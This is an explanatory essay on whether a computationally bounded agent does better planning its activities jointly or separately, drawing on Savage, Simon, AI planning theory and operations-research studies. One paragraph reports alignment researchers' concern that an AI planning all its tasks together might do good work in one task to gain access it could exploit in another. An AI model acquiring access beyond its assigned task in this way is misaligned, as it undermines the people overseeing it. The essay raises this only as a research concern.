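# One plan for all activities or separate goals: which serves an agent with limited computation better

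## What a bounded agent has to decide

An agent with several activities, each a stretch of action directed at one goal, can plan them together or one at a time. For example, a biologist might run a laboratory, save for retirement and look after an ageing parent, all within the same week and on the same salary. The biologist could make a joint plan, choosing the actions for all the activities together and taking into account how they affect each other. The laboratory's busy months would then fall when a sibling can stay with the parent, and the pension payments would drop in the years when the parent needs paid care. Or the biologist could use separate pursuit, settling each activity on its own with a research timetable, a standing order to a pension fund and a fixed visiting day, and dealing with clashes as they come.

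Whether one plan or separate goals serves the biologist better depends on how much time, memory and computation thinking uses. The biologist has a limited supply of all three and is therefore a bounded agent, as are animals, firms and computer programs. The question has a short answer for an agent without such limits.

### Why free computation favours one plan

Write *V*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) for the value of carrying out plan *a*₁ in the first activity, *a*₂ in the second, and so on. Separate pursuit produces some combination of plans (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). A joint planner chooses among all the combinations that the agent can carry out, and the separate planner's combination is one of them. So the best joint plan is worth at least as much:

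max *V*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ≥ *V*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

The result holds even when the separate plans clash. If the laboratory and pension plans both require the same thousand pounds, the biologist cannot follow both, but a joint planner could have chosen whatever the biologist does instead. The two sides are equal when the activities share no resource and do not affect each other's outcomes. *V* is then a sum with one term per activity, so maximising each term maximises the sum.

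A single plan for all activities can include its own revisions, which is one answer to the objection that separate plans are easier to change when circumstances do. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. "Break it into the bowl" is an incomplete description of an act, because a rotten egg would leave the cook to find another breakfast. A complete description includes what the cook would do then: "break it into the bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast".

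### One decision for a whole life

If Savage's reasoning is extended to everything a person does, the person has only one decision to make, how to live, and could in principle make it once and for all. Savage calls this an extreme idealisation and, where it means fixing every detail of a life in advance, "utterly ridiculous". The problem is that nobody could do the work of choosing such a policy, not that the person might later regret it, since it provides for every contingency. Savage adds that even planning a picnic or a game of chess this way is too much, after the possibilities have been limited as narrowly as is reasonable.

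Savage still keeps the ideal as a standard, and lets people apply it inside "small worlds", problems simplified until a person really can look before leaping. People simplify them by ignoring some distinctions between states of the world and treating uncertain outcomes as settled. In Savage's example, a man named Jones must choose between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars. Jones can treat these as three certain outcomes, though their value depends on future events. The convertible makes up for its fragility only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, either car is a mistake if illness in the family is about to bring a financial emergency, and a car is a good thing to own if prices are about to soar. The purchase therefore affects Jones's holidays, household and savings. Coupling is the term for how many activities affect one another, and how strongly.

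An agent that pursues separate goals in effect treats each activity as what Savage called a "small world". Savage could not formulate criteria for drawing the boundaries of these worlds and left that to judgement and experience.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon set out to replace the all-knowing rational agent of economic theory with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. This approach, known as bounded rationality, treats limited computation as a constraint on the problem, just like an animal's top speed. The main simplification is to set an aspiration level, count every outcome above it as satisfactory, and take the first option that leads to such an outcome. Simon later called this satisficing.

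Chess, one of Savage's hopeless cases, shows how much work a selective search can save. In two middle-game positions that Simon studied, sixteen moves, eight by each player, allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A search that looked only for clearly won positions, and for replies that might spoil them, examined fewer than 100. Such a search can also miss threats. Simon (1953) remarks, in an earlier draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, that the two wings of a chessboard are only loosely coupled. An attacker may therefore study one wing and ignore the other, and the opponent may then strike on the neglected side.

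### An organism with several needs and no plan

Simon's promised sequel on the environments in which such shortcuts work, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, appeared in 1956. In the autobiography *Models of My Life*, Simon describes it as a formal model of how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level without superhuman powers of computation. The organism wanders through a maze of branching paths and can see only a few moves ahead. Some of the branching points hold what it needs.

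Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, spells out a mechanism of this kind, which runs as follows.

1. Each need has a drive that grows with the time since the organism last met it. The drive grows faster where the body's store is smaller, so thirst usually outpaces hunger.
2. When a drive passes its threshold, it sets a goal. An idle organism starts on the goal at once. A busy one finishes what it is doing first, unless the need is urgent enough to interrupt.
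3. The organism looks as far as it can see and heads for the first adequate source. If it sees none, it takes some path onward and looks again.
4. Once it has met the need, it turns to the next goal in the queue, or goes back to idling.

The organism has a separate gauge and threshold for food and for water, and it never weighs one need against the other. It has no plan that covers both needs and no utility function, the single scale on which economic theory ranks all outcomes.

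Simple arithmetic shows why such a simple organism can survive. Suppose that every branching point offers ten paths, that the organism sees three moves ahead, and that one point in 10,000 holds food. Each move brings 10³ = 1,000 new points into view, and the chance that none of them holds food is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. If the organism can go 100 moves without eating, it has 97 moves to see food and three to reach it. The chance that it fails to see food in time is 0.905⁹⁷, or about 6 in 100,000. Its average successful search takes about fourteen moves, which leaves time to look for water as well. An organism that saw only the point it stood on would have about a 1% chance of finding food in time.

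This approach depends heavily on the environment, and Simon names two conditions. Meeting all the needs must take, on average, a small fraction of the available time. Hunger must also set in early enough for the body's stores to last through a likely search. In the maze above, if the organism waits until it has only 50 moves left, its chance of starving on a given search rises from 6 in 100,000 to about 9 in 1,000. These figures also assume that food is scattered at random, so that no path is a trap, and that searching for one thing does not reduce the chances of finding another. A queue is too slow when danger strikes suddenly, so the 1967 version includes interruption.

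Simon also turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", which the blog Club Troppo reprinted in *a short story by Herbert Simon* (2020). A man named Hugo lives alone in a castle of long rooms with one-way glass doors, and some of the rooms contain a laid table. When he is hungry, Hugo looks through the doors, where he can see five or six rooms ahead, and walks to the first table he sees. This takes about three hours a day, and after sleep and meals he has about ten hours left to look at murals and daydream. Then Hugo develops tastes and begins to plan menus. He gives favourite foods 10 or 15 points each, adds 5 for those he has not eaten recently, and checks his records for how long each takes to find. The menus often require ten or fifteen hours of walking. He loses his idle time and some weight, and his daily scores fall.

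The bonus makes each meal's score depend on the meals before it, so Hugo has moved from planning meals separately to something like a joint plan, which takes up the day. But Simon wrote the story to fit the model, and the lower scores in it have two causes. As Hugo plans more, his standards also rise until ordinary food earns hardly any points, and that alone would have lowered the scores.

### When a joint plan pays

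The dominance argument is sound and the maze organism survives in spite of it, because the argument leaves out the price of planning. With the price included, a bounded agent should plan jointly when

integration gain > added search cost + added running cost.

The integration gain is the value of acting on the joint plan minus the value of acting on the separate plans, not counting the computation used for planning. The joint plan here is the one the agent would actually find, which may be much worse than the best possible one. The gain can therefore be negative for a bounded agent, because a hasty plan for all activities may do worse than careful separate plans.

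An agent has to spend computation finding a plan. Finding separate plans takes computation too, so only the extra computation needed to find a joint plan counts against it. The agent also has to revise plans when things change and pass information between the parts that plan or act. Simon gives a reason to expect this work to increase with coupling. When two components work side by side and each relies on the other's results, each needs information about how recent those results are, and the timing must be more exact the more often they interact.

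All three quantities have to be in the same unit and cover the same period. The natural way to value an hour of thinking is by what the agent would otherwise have done with it; for a program, that is the other work the same processor time would have completed. Suppose a joint plan would save the biologist 120 hours a year. Finding it takes 30 hours more than making separate plans, and keeping it current takes an extra hour a week, or 52 a year. The plan then saves a net 38 hours in the first year. If the laboratory's timetable changes so often that upkeep doubles to 104 hours, the plan loses 14 hours in the first year. Over three years it still saves a net 18 hours, because the biologist has to search for it only once. A joint plan that soon becomes obsolete may not last long enough to make up for the time spent finding it.

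In the maze, the first term, the integration gain, is close to zero, which is enough to decide against a joint plan. Such a plan would save some moves by finding a route that passes food and water on one trip, but the organism idles through much of its life, so saved moves are worth almost nothing to it. After his change, Hugo has no idle hours left, so saving an hour is worth a good deal to him, but the plan that might save it has also become much harder to find.

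Working out the three terms is itself planning, and an agent that estimated them exactly would already have done most of the search, so the estimates have to be rough. Aspiration levels offer a substitute that takes less computation. If the separate plans already bring every activity up to a satisfactory level, the agent does not look for a joint one. In Simon's 1953 draft, those levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so an agent with time to spare would come to expect more and might then look for a joint plan.

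### One scale of value is not one plan

An agent that ranks all results on one scale can still use separate plans to choose its actions. The biologist might be able to say exactly how many hours in the laboratory a visit to the parent is worth and still leave the pension to a standing order for twenty years. If the activities hardly affect one another, separate plans will come close to the best total on that scale with much less effort.

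A joint plan need not serve a single ultimate goal. Simon describes a gentleman who sits down to dinner in a dinner jacket and eats, with knife and fork, roast beef that he has come by legally. Satisfying hunger is one criterion among several, and one could as well say that his goal is to dine in the jacket. In his 1953 draft, Simon considers someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work, which have no common denominator. He sets a minimum for each, and a job is satisfactory if it meets them all. The biologist could likewise look for a weekly schedule that gives the laboratory at least thirty hours, the parent two visits and the pension a fixed sum. This schedule would be a single plan that takes account of every clash between the activities without serving a master goal.

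With minimums alone, an agent cannot rank two schedules that both pass or two that both fail. Minimums also make the three-term test harder to apply, because an agent with no common scale cannot subtract hours of planning from visits to a parent. It can still check whether the joint plan would meet a minimum that the separate plans miss, and whether the time spent finding the joint plan would push some other activity below its minimum.

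Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, ask whether capable agents will adopt one plan or separate goals, because an agent with one plan has reason to make each activity serve the others. A program that planned its coding, correspondence and purchases together might do good work in one of them to gain access it could use in another, a reason it would lack if it planned them separately.

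## Find where activities interact and estimate what a joint plan gains

A joint plan can do better than separate plans only where an action in one activity changes the best action in another. To estimate the integration gain, an agent has to find these interactions and roughly gauge the size of each.

### Kinds of interaction

Computer scientists ran into this problem when writing planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In *Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions* (1992), Yang, Nau and Hendler had a planner make a plan for each goal without considering the others, and then combined the plans. They distinguish four ways the actions in these plans can interact.

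- An action in one plan may have to come before an action in another, for example because the later action would destroy something the earlier one needs. They call this action precedence.
- One action may do the useful work of several at a lower total cost, which makes the actions mergeable. A machinist who drills two holes of the same diameter in a row mounts the drill bit once instead of twice.
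- Two different actions may have to happen at the same time, as when two robot hands lift one object. Merging is optional, but here the plan fails if the actions do not coincide.
- An action in one plan may have to be the very same action as one in another. If the biologist can take only one sabbatical, the research plan and the plan for the parent's care must both mean that one.

Activities can also affect each other through something they share, without any link between particular actions. They may draw on the same resource, such as the biologist's salary or free Saturdays. They may depend on the same information, as when a doctor's estimate of how long the parent will need care matters for both the pension and the visits. They may also share a risk. If the university runs short of money, the biologist could lose the laboratory and the employer's pension contributions in the same year.

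An interaction is worth planning for only if accounting for it would change what the agent does. *Order-Sensitive Sequential Interventions on Ideal Lattices* (2026) tests this for the order of actions, using logs of real action sequences. In the groups of cases where order had a strong effect, a planner that accounted for order did better on held-out data than a fixed reference sequence. Where the effect was weak, it chose much like simpler planners.

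### Two errands

Yang and colleagues illustrate merging with John, who wants bread and milk. He lives one mile from a bakery and one mile from a dairy, which are 1.5 miles apart. If he plans the errands separately, he drives to each shop and back, 4 miles in all. If he goes straight from one shop to the other, he drives 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5 miles. The integration gain is half a mile, or an eighth of the driving.

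The gain depends on where the shops are. If they are *a* and *b* miles from home and *d* miles from each other, separate trips take 2*a* + 2*b* miles and the merged trip takes *a* + *d* + *b*, so merging saves *a* + *b* − *d*. In the example from *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans* (Nau, 1993), each shop is two miles from home and one mile from the other, so John drives 5 miles instead of 8. If the shops were a mile from home in opposite directions, merging would save nothing, because the road between them would pass his home.

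Nau calls this an enabling-condition interaction, where an action taken for one goal also makes another goal easier to reach. A planner that works on each goal independently cannot detect it. Comparing the best separate plans is not enough either, because the best plan for one goal may not be part of the best joint plan. Yang and colleagues give the example of delivering food and equipment to the same place. A plane could drop the food by parachute, but it has to land to deliver the equipment. The parachute is cheaper for delivering the food alone, but if a plane has to land anyway, it can carry the food too.

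Savings of this kind can also exclude one another. Nau describes a choice between two actions that achieve the same goal. One also helps with a second goal, and the other with a third. The agent can get only one of these savings, so adding up all the possible savings may overestimate the gain from a joint plan.

### A table for five activities

Suppose the biologist also teaches a course and owns a house that needs repairs, making five activities and ten pairs. For each pair, the table below gives the kind of interaction and a guess at the hours a year the biologist would save by planning the two together, with money converted into hours at the biologist's rate of pay.

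| | Teaching | Parent's care | Retirement saving | House repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | mergeable actions, 30 | actions that must coincide, 45 | shared risk, 4 | none |
| Teaching | | shared time, 15 | none | none |
| Parent's care | | | shared money and information, 5 | order, 3 |
| Retirement saving | | | | shared money, 18 |

One batch of cell cultures can serve both the research and the students' practical class. The laboratory's busiest weeks have to coincide with the sibling's stays, and the builders have to finish a downstairs bathroom before the parent can come to stay. The guessed gains add up to 120 hours, the figure assumed in the earlier calculation of when a joint plan is worthwhile. Links among the laboratory, teaching and care account for 90 of those hours, links between saving and repairs for 18, and links between the two groups for the other 12.

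Planning some activities together can turn out worse than planning none together, so 108 of the 120 hours is only a first estimate of what the biologist would gain by making one plan for each group. *Integrated Optimization of Sequential Processes* (2021), which applies its analysis to public transport, includes a three-stage problem where planning one stage after another happens to give the best overall result and a partly joint plan gives a worse one. A joint plan for two stages may improve their combined result but leave the next stage worse off. For example, a joint plan for the biologist's research and teaching could fill every Saturday and leave no day for repairs. Planning the last stages together avoids this problem because there is no later stage to harm.

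### Pooled reserves

Most agents keep reserves for surprises, and one shared reserve can be much smaller than the total of separate ones. Suppose an agent has nine activities whose needs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 units, and wants to cover two standard deviations. Nine separate reserves of 20 units total 180 units. With a shared reserve, the variances add up to 9 × 10² = 900, so the standard deviation of the total need is 30 units and the agent needs a reserve of only 60.

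The smaller pool is also less likely to run out. If the needs follow a normal distribution, the pool falls short about 2% of the time, while at least one of the nine separate reserves falls short about 19% of the time. However, a shortage in the pool may affect several activities at once.

Most of this saving disappears when needs rise and fall together. For *n* activities with standard deviation *σ* and a correlation of *ρ* between every pair, the pool has to hold

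2*σ*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

With a correlation of 0.5, the nine activities need a pool of about 134 units, which saves a quarter of the 180 rather than two thirds. With a correlation of 1, pooling saves nothing. Adding more activities doesn't help much either, because at a correlation of 0.5 the pool can never fall below about 71% of the separate total. The biologist should ask which surprises would happen together. If the parent falls ill, care will cost more in the same months that the laboratory loses working hours.

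An agent can pool its reserves and still plan each activity separately, as long as it has a rule for drawing on the pool. Where it could do this, the saving from pooling should not count towards the gain from a full joint plan.

### When weak links can be ignored

The biologist's activities fall into two groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between them. Simon's term for this structure is "nearly decomposable". He illustrates it in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In Simon's table of heat flows, the figure is 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and 1 or 2 between cubicles on either side of a room wall.

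If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room will have evened out after several hours while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building will be at almost one temperature. Simon draws two general conclusions:

1. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. One thermometer per room is then enough to follow the whole building.

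In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) showed mathematically that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with a small system that has one variable for each subsystem.

The first conclusion means that the biologist can draw up this month's laboratory timetable without thinking about the pension. The second means that the pension plan will eventually have to include how much the parent's care costs each year, but not which days the visits fall on. An annual cost too small to notice can still matter in the end. If care takes £500 a year out of the pension contributions, and the fund would have grown by 4% a year, the biologist has about £20,800 less after 25 years. A planner can therefore ignore the link when looking one year ahead, but not when looking 25 years ahead.

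The more accurate the answer needs to be, the weaker the links must be. Fisher and Ando (1962) explain in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* that any standard short of exactness can be met with links that are weak enough, even if they are not zero.

The original theorem also requires each group to settle internally faster than influence passes between groups, and each element to belong to exactly one group. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) point out these conditions in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* and see little reason to expect large, varied networks to meet them. The biologist's house repairs, for instance, belong both with saving, because of the cost, and with care, because of the bathroom.

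Yu and colleagues therefore score each group separately, by following a random walker that moves from element to element along the links. A group scores well if the walker tends to stay inside it and soon spreads evenly over it. An element may belong to several groups or to none. They tested the method on a standard power-network model made of three linked copies of the same network. When they replaced one copy with a single variable, the results still matched the full simulation well. The match was much worse when they cut the network in two arbitrarily and collapsed one piece.

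Their method also shows that the right grouping depends on the time scale. They built a network of 256 nodes in which groups of 16 sit inside groups of 64. Over very short times, the best-scoring group around a node was the node itself. Over longer times, it became the group of 16, then the group of 64, and finally the whole network. An agent may need to group the same activities differently when planning a week than when planning a decade.

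Near-decomposability fails most obviously where one element has strong links to nearly everything. In Simon's example from economics, most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them. A person's salary and weekly hours are similarly linked to nearly all of their activities. The introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity* mentions such cross-cutting links and notes that Simon could only hope they mattered less than the links within the hierarchy. Where activities are linked through a single budget, charging them all the same price per unit they use may be enough to handle the connection.

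### How the gain grows with coupling

These theorems describe how a system behaves, not how much value an agent loses by ignoring a link. A small model gives an idea of the loss. Let an agent put effort *x* into one activity and *y* into another, with total value

*V* = *x* − *x*²/2 + *y* − *y*²/2 + *cxy*,

where *c* is the strength of the coupling, here between 0 and 1. An agent that ignores the last term sets both efforts to 1 and gets 1 + *c*. A joint planner sets both to 1/(1 − *c*) and gets 1/(1 − *c*). The integration gain is the difference, *c*²/(1 − *c*).

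Because the gain depends on the square of *c*, a joint plan gains very little when coupling is weak. It adds 1% to the value of the separate plans at *c* = 0.1 and 33% at *c* = 0.5. An agent that plans separately still gets most of the benefit of a weak link without planning for it, and misses only what it could have gained by adjusting its efforts.

Many weak links can add up to a strong one. If six activities each have a link of 0.1 to all the others, each activity's links sum to 0.5, and a joint plan again adds 33%. An agent that checks its activities two at a time would see fifteen negligible links and could wrongly conclude that it has nothing to gain from a joint plan.

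The model is smooth, so a small change in one activity has only a small effect on the other. *Simon on complexity*, a 2013 blog post, objects to near-decomposability because in many systems a slight difference at the start can lead to a large one later. Deadlines and thresholds are everyday examples. A visit to the parent that runs two hours over normally has little effect on the laboratory, but it could cost three years of funding if the grant application was due that evening. An agent should look for such links one by one, since an estimate of average coupling will not reveal them.

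### What measured comparisons have found

In the operations research paper *Coordination of production and distribution planning* (1994), Chandra and Fisher measured the integration gain for a plant that makes several products and trucks them to shops. They solved 132 test cases twice, first scheduling production and truck routes separately and then planning both in one model. Planning jointly cut operating costs by 3% to 20%. According to a summary in Wharton Magazine, the savings increased with the number of products, the number of customers and the length of time the plan covered.

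Savings vary even more in later studies of similar problems. Hrabec, Hvattum and Hoff (2022), in *The value of integrated planning for production, inventory, and routing decisions*, combined the results of 11 studies and estimated an average saving of 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6% to 15.6%. Average savings in the individual studies ranged from 2.3% to 28%.

Part of the variation seems to come from how much of the total cost a joint plan can affect. Hrabec and colleagues found five studies that broke costs down. Integration saved 2.3% where production made up about 80% of the cost, 4.2% where it made up about 64%, and 11.6% where it made up a third and distribution made up 60%. Five studies are few, but the pattern makes sense because a factory has to make the goods whatever route the trucks take. The studies conflict on other conditions. For example, three found that integration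 saves more when each truck can carry more, and a fourth found that it saves less.

The measured gain also depends on how good the joint plan is. When several teams tested joint planners against the same two-step method on the same 90 problems, an early planner saved 11.7% on average, and two later ones saved about 24% and 25%. In another study that Hrabec and colleagues review, joint planning gave the better result in only about 72% of cases. Hrabec and colleagues conclude that a joint planner whose solution may be more than about 11% worse than the best possible could do no better than a separate planner, which needs far less computation.

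A poor separate plan makes joint planning look better than it is. Toptal and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, compared three ways of planning production and transport. A fully joint plan cost 18.9% less than a plan that fixed production first and then arranged transport by a crude rule. Fixing production first but planning transport more carefully cost 10.1% less than the crude plan, so better separate planning could achieve about half of the apparent gain from integration. Similarly, a joint plan may seem to help the biologist only because the laboratory is badly organised.

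*Designing battery swapping and charging networks for electric freight transport* (2026) measures the gain from joint planning separately from the gain from considering many demand scenarios. Its full plan chooses sites, batteries and trucks together and accounts for 50 demand scenarios. One comparison plan keeps the joint choice but uses average demand. Others keep the 50 scenarios but choose the sites without full knowledge of later costs. Each comparison plan lacks one advantage of the full plan, so the difference in cost between the two measures what that advantage is worth.

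The smallest gain in these comparisons comes from an electricity grid. *Dynamic Robust Transmission Expansion Planning* (2015) compares a plan that covers all years at once with one made year by year. The two plans are the same except that the joint plan builds one line in year 9 instead of year 10. The joint plan costs 188,001.288 million euros in total and the other costs 188,002.146 million, a saving of less than 0.0005%. But that is still 858,000 euros for about one extra minute of computing, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to whether a joint plan is worthwhile.

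The biologist can use these results as a rough check on the estimate. If the five activities take 2,400 hours a year, saving 120 hours would be a 5% saving, towards the lower end of the measured range. The check is weak because the published figures come from supply chains, not households, and may be too high. Hrabec and colleagues warn that researchers may not publish comparisons in which integration saved little. Only two of the 20 articles they reviewed used data from real companies, and the other 18 used randomly generated test problems.

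### Inconsistent trade-offs

Another argument for unity is based on what an agent wants rather than on its schedule. If an agent trades one good for another at different rates in different activities, it wastes some of both. Suppose the biologist pays £40 for a taxi to gain an hour in the laboratory, and on another day spends an hour driving across town to save £10 on tiles. By taking the bus and having the tiles delivered, the biologist would spend the same amount of time and save £30. Philosophers and economists use such cases in what they call coherence arguments to conclude that an agent does best to put consistent values on everything it cares about.

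*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. In one example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what used to cost $5. Grace compares such an agent to a company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities, each of whom undoes some of the last one's work.

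Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that requiring coherence rules out no behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some measure of value. On that view, the gym assistant might simply like accepting offers. Grace answers that it matters what the assistant actually wants. If it wants its user to have money, it has a reason to stop wasting a dollar a week, even if its purchases would be consistent with some other goal. Grace expects agents to pursue their goals more forcefully as they correct such waste, but does not know how strong the pressure to correct it is, and notes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

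Even an agent under strong pressure to make consistent trade-offs would not need one plan. The biologist can stop losing the £30 by applying a single rule, such as "an hour is worth £20", in every activity. The biologist would then decide against the taxi when planning the research and have the tiles delivered when planning the repair, without having to consider the two plans together. The rate has to be about right, because if it were too low, the activities would take more hours than there are in the week. But finding one good rate is a much smaller task than choosing every action together.

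With only a common rate, the agent also misses much of the integration gain. Even if John values a mile of driving the same when he buys bread as when he buys milk, he will still drive 4 miles if he plans the errands separately, because neither plan includes a trip from one shop to the other. Consistent values also cannot make the laboratory's busy weeks coincide with the sibling's stays. To get these gains, the agent has to compare the plans themselves, either by making them together or by merging them afterwards.

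## Estimate the cost of finding a joint plan

An agent that compares whole plans has to search through them, and the number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of activities.

### Why the cost is exponential

In *Divide and Conquer in Multi-agent Planning*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1994) measure a planner's work with two numbers. The branching factor, *b*, is the average number of new states that can be reached from a given state with one action. The depth, *d*, is the number of actions in the best plan. One action can lead to about *b* states and two actions to about *b*², so a brute-force search has to examine about *b*ᵈ states before it finds the plan.

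With twelve options at each step, there are 144 sequences of two actions, 1,728 of three and about 8.9 trillion of twelve. Suppose the twelve actions serve four unrelated activities, each with three options at a time and three steps to take. A planner that treats each activity separately examines 3³ = 27 sequences per activity, or 108 in all. At a million sequences a second, the joint search takes 103 days and the four separate searches take about a ten-thousandth of a second in total.

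The computer scientist Richard Korf analysed this saving in 1987. If a goal splits into *n* independent subgoals of equal size, each has about *b*/*n* options and *d*/*n* steps, so the total falls from *b*ᵈ to

*n* × (*b*/*n*)^(*d*/*n*).

Splitting the goal thus divides both the base and the exponent by *n*, and dividing the exponent reduces the number of sequences more. Four searches of three steps each, with twelve options at every step, would cover 4 × 12³ = 6,912 sequences, while one search of twelve steps with three options at every step would cover 3¹² = 531,441.

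Much of the joint search is spent deciding the order of actions. An agent can interleave four three-step plans in 369,600 ways, and if the activities are independent, they all have the same result. Some planners therefore leave the order of two actions open until there is a reason to fix it. Yang and colleagues note that this approach handles conflicts more efficiently but still takes exponential time in most interesting cases.

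Simon's satisficing agent, which takes the first plan that is good enough, often escapes these numbers in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to. Bäckström and Jonsson show in *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* that for many classes of problem, finding any plan at all takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proofs rest on the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve in the worst case. Under a stronger version, the worst case for many of these classes is roughly 2ᵛ steps for *v* yes-or-no facts, so ten more facts make the search about a thousand times longer. The fastest known methods usually need exponential memory as well, and planners often run out of memory in practice.

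Korf's full saving applies when activities are independent, in which case a joint plan offers no advantage over separate plans. The interactions that make a joint plan worth having also increase the computation needed to find it.

### Goals that undo one another

How much of the saving survives depends on whether reaching one goal disturbs another. Korf's analysis distinguishes three cases.

- Goals are independent if the plans for them do not interact, like the biologist's research and house repairs. The agent keeps the whole saving.
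- Goals are serializable if the agent can reach them in some order without ever undoing one it has already reached. The biologist can have the downstairs bathroom built and then invite the parent to stay.
- Goals are non-serializable if no such order exists, so that every route to the full set breaks a finished goal at least temporarily.

Sources differ on how much computation the serializable case saves. Ephrati and Rosenschein say it saves as much as independence. Yang and colleagues report that Korf could not establish a clear-cut saving, but that protecting finished goals rules out many actions, which often reduces the branching factor considerably. The more cautious view seems right, because protecting a finished goal can also force a detour. In the example with twelve options, an activity that needs five steps instead of three takes 248,832 sequences instead of 1,728. The agent may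 also have to find the right order for the goals. Trying all 24 orders of four goals, at 6,912 sequences each, would take about 166,000 sequences, still a tiny fraction of 8.9 trillion.

The standard example of the non-serializable case is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle that Gerald Sussman discussed in a 1973 doctoral dissertation. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. It has two goals, A on B and B on C. Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) goes through both orders:

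1. If the agent starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then cannot move B without taking A off again.
2. If it starts with B on C, it makes a tower with A at the bottom. It then has to take B off again to free A.

The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Cardiff University's *Blocks World* lists this as six steps, because the agent has to pick up and put down each block. The agent starts on the first goal, leaves it to achieve the second, and then returns to it. It could not have produced this sequence by carrying out a complete plan for one goal and then a complete plan for the other.

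Sussman's program, HACKER, first treated such goals as independent and then repaired the clashes. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, points out that this particular clash comes from how the puzzle's goals are stated. With a third goal, that C be on the table, the agent can build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything. If the biologist's research and care plans keep undoing each other, adding a goal that comes before both, such as agreeing on the sibling's dates, may similarly help.

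Leaving a plan partly open can also help. With the plan "move C to the table, and at some later point move A onto B", a planner can still insert B's move between the two steps, which it can't do if the plan fixes them back to back. Arizona State University's *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* calls two goals trivially serializable when a planner can extend every partial plan for either goal into a plan for both. It recommends the planner whose plans commit to as much as possible while the goals in most problems remain trivially serializable.

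Korf argues that such repairs would probably not be enough for Rubik's Cube, where every published method disturbs finished pieces to place the rest. He examined all 3,674,160 positions of the 2 × 2 × 2 cube and tested four measures of progress, including the number of pieces in place. None correlated positively with how close the cube was to being solved, and positions that looked nearly finished were, on average, further from the solution than a typical position. An agent whose goals interact this strongly cannot judge how much planning is left by counting the goals it has already fitted into the plan.

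Korf's remedy was to store fixed sequences of moves, called macros, that disturb finished pieces and then restore them while placing one more. Finding the whole set of macros takes about as long as solving a single cube without them, and the program can then solve any cube with almost no search. In the worst case, its solutions are longer than the best possible by a factor equal to the number of subgoals. The biologist could likewise work out one routine for a clash that comes back every year, which would spread the planning effort over many years.

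### A bound for loosely coupled activities

Most agents have activities that are neither fully independent nor all interdependent. In *From One to Many*, Brafman and Domshlak worked out how the computation needed for planning increases between these extremes. They studied teams of cooperating agents, but *On the complexity of planning for agent teams* (2013) extends the approach to a single agent by treating each of its activities as a member of a team.

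Brafman and Domshlak call an action internal if no other activity affects or depends on it, and public otherwise. When several trucks deliver packages, driving is internal to each truck, but loading a package that another truck could also pick up is public. A truck's plan is then a short list of public actions, which they call coordination points, with driving in between. Their method searches over these lists first.

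1. Allow each activity one coordination point.
2. List every public action the activity could take there, and when.
3. Discard the choices that the activity cannot support with its own internal actions.
4. Look for a combination of the remaining choices in which every public action has what it needs at the right time.
5. If there is none, allow one more coordination point per activity and start again.

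The worst-case cost is of the order of

*f*(*I*) · exp(*δ*) + exp(*δω*).

Here *I* is the amount of computation needed to plan the hardest activity alone, and *f* adjusts it for the requirement to include the chosen public actions. The first coupling parameter, *δ*, is the smallest number of coordination points that a joint plan can have in its busiest activity. It depends on the task. For example, the laboratory may have to supply cell cultures to the course once a term, or fit in with the parent's care every week.

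The second parameter, *ω*, is the tree-width of the network of activities, a measure of how tangled the network is. Two activities are linked if one can change something the other relies on, or if both can change something that a third relies on. The tree-width is 1 for a chain, a star or any other connected network without loops, however large. It is close to the number of activities if every activity is linked to every other.

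The computation needed to find a joint plan grows exponentially only in *δ* and *ω*. If both stay fixed, it grows polynomially with the number of activities and the length of their plans. A person with twenty activities that rarely interact may therefore find a joint plan more easily than a person with five that interact every day.

Suppose that each of the biologist's five activities has ten possible public actions and needs at most two of them. Five activities with two coordination points each give ten time slots, so an activity has 10 × 10 = 100 ways to place one public action and 45 × 100 = 4,500 ways to place two, or 4,600 lists in all. Fitting the lists together takes up to about 5 × 4,600^(*ω* + 1) steps, so raising *ω* by 1 multiplies this upper limit by 4,600.

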